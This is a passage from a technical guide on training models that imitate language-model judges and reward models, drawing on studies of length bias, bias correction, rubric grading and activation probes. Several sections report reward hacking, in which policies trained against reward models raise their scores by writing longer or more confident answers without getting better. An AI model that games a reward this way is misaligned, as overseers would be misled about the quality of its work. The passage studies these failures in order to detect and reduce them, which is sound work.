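To test whether a trained copy inherits the majority effect from its judge, a developer could fine-tune the same base model twice, once on verdicts from a judge with a strong majority effect and once on verdicts from a judge without one, and keep everything else the same. If only the copy of the first judge showed the effect, the effect would have come from the verdicts.

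The shared errors also limit how much a second language-model judge can help. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to one of the three judges, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's.

### Training a model against the copy

If the copy will supply rewards, the last test is to train another model on those rewards. This can expose weaknesses in the copy that fixed test sets miss.

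In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with reward models, using three preference datasets. The labels in WebGPT came from human raters, and those in the Stack data came from upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one meant to be good and the other bad. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

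All three language models started to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards only within each band. If $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into band $b$, and $\bar{R}_b$ is the average reward there, the gain that doesn't come from length is

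$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\big(\bar{R}_b^{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_b^{\text{before}}\big).$$

On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 within the bands. Nearly the whole gain came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when the answer $y$ has the target length $L$. For WebGPT, $L$ was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens got a reward of 0.5. Another method, included for comparison, was to have the untrained model write eight answers and keep the longest. The table shows how often each method beat an ordinary answer from the untrained model.

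| Preference data | Learned reward (%) | Length-only reward (%) | Longest of eight (%) | Share of learned reward's gain not from length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58 | 56 | 48 | 2 |
| Stack | 58 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| RLCD | 63 | 64 | 52 | 27 |

Training with a reward for length alone produced nearly all the improvement that the learned rewards did. Simulated annotators built on commercial language models judged the answers, and they may themselves have favoured long ones. That preference can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers won less often than those of the model trained for length, despite being longer on average. Both kinds of training included a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without it, the model trained for length alone won just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged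 repetition and led the model to write more descriptive answers.

The experiment shows that a better win rate after training is weak evidence that the reward model recognises quality, since a formula that doesn't use the text's meaning achieved the same. It doesn't prove that the reward models had learned only length, because about half of the gain on the Stack data was independent of length.

The reward models' mistakes are further evidence that they used length as a shortcut. When a reward model strongly preferred the wrong answer in a training pair, that answer was usually the longer one. The longer answer was the correct choice in only 56 to 63% of pairs, so even a modest imbalance in the data produced a strong link between length and reward.

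A developer can run the same test on a small scale. While a model trains against the copy, the developer regularly collects the model's answers, records their length and the copy's score, and has people compare some of them with earlier answers of similar length. If the copy's score keeps rising but people's preference for the newer answers does not, the model has learned to raise the score without writing answers that people like better.

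Later work suggests that stronger reward models are still biased, although length may no longer be the main bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases and found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, was still highly susceptible to several of them. Seven of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave a better answer a lower probability after it was padded, and all eight did so after an invented citation was added to it. Training against most of these models might therefore discourage long answers and citations, though Lukassen and colleagues did not try it.

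Such training could also exploit shifts in probability that leave the verdict unchanged. On 19 to 24% of prompts, adding a claim of majority support, changing the tone, adding a citation or swapping the answers shifted the median decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict.

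## Choosing a better target to copy than the raw verdict

To keep a copy from inheriting the judge's biases, a developer can train it on something other than the judge's raw verdicts. The main options are to replace the judge with a simple model of it, correct the training for a surface feature, have the judge grade against written criteria, or read a preference from the judge's internal activations. Each option requires something that training on raw verdicts doesn't, such as valid cues, an official answer or human labels.

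### A simple model of the judge

A crude model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists.

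*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects similar cases, some with much larger gaps. In one, students predicted other students' grades. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average, while linear models of those predictions reached 0.50.

The usual explanation is consistency. A person may give a test score more weight on one day than on another, but a formula always applies the same weights. Let $R$ be the correlation between the expert's judgments and the model's predictions, and $r_M$ the correlation between those predictions and the true outcome. The model leaves a remainder, the part of the judgments that it doesn't reproduce, and $r_E$ is the correlation between this remainder and the outcome. The expert's own correlation with the outcome is then

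$$r_J = R\,r_M + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;r_E.$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.8 and $r_M$ is 0.5. If the remainder is mostly noise, with $r_E = 0.1$, the expert reaches 0.46 and the model does better. If the remainder contains insight, with $r_E = 0.4$, the expert reaches 0.64 and the model does worse because it leaves that insight out. At this value of $R$, the model does better only when $r_E$ is less than a third of $r_M$.

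This treatment suits a language-model judge poorly if the model of the judge uses only length and formatting, because the remainder then includes everything the judge gained from the content of the answers. There is also little noise to remove, since the 2026 judges in the swap test repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts. If a judge gives its usual verdict 98% of the time and that verdict is right on 80% of pairs, a single verdict is right 78.8% of the time. Removing all the randomness would gain 1.2 percentage points, most of which the developer could get by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

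Dawes also found that models with random weights did about as well as the models fitted to people, as long as each weight kept its direction, so that a cue known to favour an outcome still counted in its favour. The random models reached average correlations of 0.30 for the diagnoses and 0.51 for the grades. Equal weights did better, at 0.34 and 0.60. Consistency was therefore only part of the reason the fitted models worked, and the experts' main contribution had been to know which cues mattered and in which direction.

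The method works only if that is true, and it may not be true of length. On AlpacaEval's instructions, choosing the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the shorter answer is better in 79.9% of pairs. A linear model fitted in one of these settings would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong in the other.

A linear model could still be a good target if its cues were facts about content, such as whether a total is correct or a cited source exists. Fitting the weights would take only a few hundred verdicts. Most of the work would be establishing those facts for every answer.

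### Correcting the training for a surface feature

A developer can also keep the full reward model and try to remove one feature's influence on it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features together. A simple program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The training loss then includes a penalty on the correlation between the reward $R$ and each feature $\phi_j$,

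$$\lambda \sum_j \text{corr}(R, \phi_j)^2,$$

calculated over each batch of answers. A second change demands a slightly larger score gap when two answers have similar features, so training puts more effort into pairs that the features can't separate.

The resulting reward model, PRISM, gave scores whose correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero, while the scores of a standard reward model built on the same language model correlated strongly with length. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method, and 71.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1%.

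RM-Bench shows that PRISM is weaker than its correlations suggest. The benchmark presents every correct and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. PRISM chose correctly in 90.6% of Easy pairs but only 46.9% of Hard ones, so style still decided many of its choices. The runner-up scored 46.6% on Hard pairs.

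When answers to different questions are mixed together, a reward can rise with length within every question and still show no overall correlation with length, if the questions that call for long answers tend to get lower scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar when they retested a published length correction on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual questions, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

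#### Reweighting the training pairs

Better evidence that a correction can change a reward model's choices comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They changed how much each training pair counts, then trained the reward model again:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way, here on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of it, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs of RM-Bench.
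3. From these losses, estimate how giving a training pair more weight would change the loss on each group.
4. Choose weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.
5. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

The estimate in step 3 is called a susceptibility. For a training pair $z$ it is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on a group of benchmark pairs, $\ell_z$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. If versions that do well on the training pair also tend to do well on the Hard pairs, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative, so more weight on that training pair should lower the Hard loss. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which meant swapping the preferred and the rejected answer.

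The table gives the accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs. The broad target has one group for each difficulty level, and the fine target splits each level into five subject areas.

| Training | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, broad target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fine target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

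With the broad target, the reward model gained 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on the Easy ones. Accuracy on the Normal pairs should have risen if the model had also become better at judging content, but it fell by 1.5 points. The model mostly stopped using style without replacing it with anything better. On questions from ordinary chat, however, average accuracy over the three levels rose by about four points, and style no longer gave an advantage, with accuracy at 65.5% on Easy pairs and 65.9% on Hard ones.

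Changing the target can be worthwhile even if its gains and losses are equal when the copy supplies rewards, because a model trained on those rewards learns to produce the long, wrong answers that the copy overrates.

The broad target also cut Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Because the longer answer had won, the method cut the average weight of those pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on the Hard pairs remained.

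Weights based on length alone did far worse. They overcorrected, making the reward model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and they lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more. A rule that uses only word counts treats pairs where the longer answer wins because of its length the same as pairs where it wins because the alternative is a refusal.

The method takes a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each target required a full retraining. Weights from one model improved results on the Hard pairs by 16.0 points for a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a model from another family. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

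#### When the pressure moves to another feature

A correction can succeed on its own feature and still make the trained model worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length,

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that would have noticed nothing. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started.

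Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. A length penalty discourages hedging, because caveats add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a direct effect of brevity, since a small model may also get more facts wrong when it writes less. In either case, the penalty made the answers somewhat shorter but also worse.

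To tell a real correction from a substitution, they compare the model trained on the corrected reward with the model trained on the original one. For each unwanted feature $\phi_j$ other than the corrected one, they calculate the change in its average,

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{corrected}}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[\phi_j],$$

and they also measure the change in true quality. A correction succeeds only if quality rises and every $\Delta_j$ is zero. Both measurements require answers that the trained models write. A fixed set of test pairs can't supply them, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can separate success from failure in general. They construct four cases with the same reward, the same correction and the same test data, which differ only in the model that the developer starts from. Every score on the test data is identical, yet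 the correction works in one case and lowers true quality in another.

None of the 30 published corrections surveyed comes with enough evidence to establish that it removed a bias without overcorrecting it or moving it to another feature. For twelve of them, the papers report better answers after training, but not what happened to other features. The remedy is to optimise at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, even if only by picking the highest-scoring of several answers, and to report length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

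### Grades against explicit criteria

A developer can give a judge less to decide instead of correcting its preferences. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, ranging from one-point short answers to 25-point essays. A frontier model first extracted the official answers and marking criteria that the examiners had published in the exam papers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two of their makers' cheaper models, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations graded every answer three times.

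Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in the judges' grades, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Luna's average grade rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks when it used more effort to write, while more effort in grading changed a judge's average grade by at most 0.006. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same grades as the cheaper judges.

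Lin also checked that the judges weren't agreeing on a wrong scale. They gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings, and they gave a sheet with the official answers an average of 0.990.

Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, probably because an answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better. Length alone doesn't seem to have raised scores, since Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but scored almost the same on average (0.875 against 0.868). Neither family of judges favoured its own answers, although GPT-5 had done so strongly when it graded programs criterion by criterion.

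#### What the official answer contributes

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed parts of it for 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers again. Agreement is measured with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the detailed criteria added almost nothing. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and the average grade rose by 0.074 of full marks. The judges could still separate good and bad answers to a maths question, which they could solve themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the answers shrank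 to about a third. More reasoning effort also began to help again.

Easy imitation is therefore a good sign here. When a small judge and a large one agree without a rubric, they may share a shortcut. In Lin's experiment, the two judges agreed less when Lin removed the official answer, so both were evidently comparing the answers with it. The rubric already contained the difficult part of the judgment, and the rest was simple enough for a small model. For the same reason, a mistake in the official answer would lead every judge to the same wrong grades.

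The method fails where nobody can write down the right answer. On six questions without published criteria, mostly free writing, the ICC was only 0.466. It was low because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark, though they disagreed no more than they did elsewhere. With judge noise of 0.05, the ICC is 0.94 if the scores of different answers typically vary by 0.2, but 0.50 if they vary by only 0.05. Even on a rubric with 26 levels, the essays' scores stayed within 0.04 of each other. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may be unable to rank good prose. No human marked the answers, so the experiment can't show which.

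#### How small the judge can be

Luna and Sonnet 5 are cheap but still capable. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested much smaller judges, 16 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time with a one-word verdict. Two models of about 4 billion parameters reached 88%. A judge can be too small, though, as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 43% of the time with one-word verdicts and 66% when it reasoned first.

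Those questions came from maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and a program supplied the true labels by comparing final answers. When a program can do that reliably, a developer doesn't need a judge. Small judges are more useful when the official answer is a sentence or a list of points that can be worded in many ways.

Judges that were good at checking solutions against a reference were not always good at open-ended scoring. They tended to agree with human ratings of summaries, and Phi-4 again came first, with a correlation of 0.52. The link was weaker for conversations, where Laddha and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 ranked ninth of the 16 judges there, with a correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. The prompt also easily swayed some small judges. When told to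 be lenient, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began to accept wrong answers and its accuracy fell from 87% to 77%, while Phi-4 hardly changed.

A model trained to copy such grades also needs the official answer as input. An ordinary reward model $R(q,a)$ doesn't receive it, so it has to work out the right answer itself or rely on features that tend to accompany high grades, such as length. A model $R(q,k,a)$ that also receives the official answer $k$ can instead learn to compare $a$ with $k$. A fine-tuned judge or a decision model can take the official answer in its prompt.

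### Reading the judge's activations

For open-ended comparisons without an official answer, the judge may contain more information about quality than its verdicts reflect. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded these just before a judge gave its verdict and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from them. They left the judge unchanged.

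Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The table gives averages over 50 open judges, except for the length rule, which doesn't use a judge.

| Method | Match with human labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6 |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 79.9 |
| Probe | 84.6 |
| Probe, with surface features removed | 68.6 |
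| Same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7 |

Much of the jump from 45.6% to 84.6% comes from length, so it is not good evidence that the judges identified the better answer internally and then gave the wrong verdict. A rule that only compares lengths scores within five points of the probe, and a probe can easily learn that rule because the activations also carry information about length.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the part of the activations that nine surface features could predict, including length, position and formatting. The probe still matched 68.6% of the labels, about 18 points more than with shuffled labels. In a separate check on pairs balanced for length, a simpler probe reached 68.4%, while the verdicts reached 48.2%. The activations evidently contain some information about quality. The 68.6% is the fairer estimate of how much, though it may also reflect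 surface features that they didn't measure, such as tone.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the judge uses this information. But Mukherjee and Sitaram found that changing activations in the middle layers could reverse a verdict, and that they could remove part of a judge's bias this way. Switching off a few components reduced the position effect by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing the direction in the activations that represented length eliminated the preference for longer answers and slightly reversed it. Yet the judges' agreement with human labels stayed the same. As with the reweighted reward model, removing a bias did not by itself improve judgment.

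#### Where the probe doesn't help

The probe's advantage depends heavily on the data. On RewardBench 2, it matched 90.7% of the labels, compared with 68.4% for verdicts averaged over both orders. On MT-Bench, the figures were 75.6% and 69.7%. It nearly disappeared on Chatbot Arena (63.1% against 61.6%) and JudgeBench (54.8% against 54.5%), and on HH-RLHF the probe did worse than the verdicts (55.5% against 58.2%). The probe's gains over single verdicts tended to be larger on benchmarks with higher surface-confound scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks.

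There was also no gain on two sets of answers in Indian languages that judges scored one at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because an answer scored alone can't be preferred over another for being longer. But the judges' scores and the probe's both had almost no correlation with the human scores on either set, so the result is weak evidence about whether a good rubric judge's verdicts leave anything out.

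The probe also needs human labels from the same kind of data it will be applied to. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, it did 29 points worse than the judge's own verdicts. The probe learns to reproduce human labels from the judge's activations, and a developer who has such labels can also use them to fine-tune the judge.

With 256 labels, fine-tuning a small set of added weights reached 88.1% on LLMBar, compared with 77.4% for a simple probe and 43.7% for the unaided verdict. Averaged over three benchmarks, the figures were 72.4%, 63.4% and 55.0%. The probe beat one attempt to retrain all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge, 75.3% to 65.9%, but that attempt used untuned standard settings and lost much of the judge's accuracy on safety questions.

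The probe's advantage is that it takes little compute. For the 24-billion-parameter judge, the simple version has 41 adjustable numbers and requires two runs of the judge per pair, one in each order. But the judge must be an open model, because companies that sell access to a frontier judge don't provide its activations.

#### Training on the probe's labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the probe's predictions as training labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on LLMBar preferences from three sources and tested it on held-out pairs with human labels. The model scored 46.3% when trained with the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good, the three scores were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%.

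The LLMBar result is large enough to matter, even with only 80 test pairs. But it doesn't show that the trained model learned to judge quality, because always choosing the shorter answer would score about as well as the model's 78.7%. To find out, the developer would have to test the model on pairs in which the longer answer is better.

### An order of choice

Someone building a copy could go through the options in this order:

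1. If a program can check the answers, use the program. If not, but someone can write down the right answer, have a judge grade against it and include it in the copy's input. A few grades from human markers will show whether the official answers are sound.
2. If there is no official answer, get the judge's verdicts in both orders and combine them. Then collect a few hundred human labels on the kind of pairs that the copy will judge. Where the combined verdicts match the labels about as well as people match each other, they are a reasonable target.
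3. Where they don't, use the human labels to fine-tune the judge, or train a probe if the budget is too small for that, and relabel the training pairs with the result. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest trying a probe when length alone predicts at least 75% of the human labels. Check accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse.
4. Correct for a surface feature only after a test such as padding has shown that the copy relies on it. Then train a model against the corrected copy and check its answers for new faults as well as the old one.
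5. Use a simple linear model as the target only if every cue in it has a known and stable link to quality. Otherwise, keep it as a baseline that the copy has to beat.
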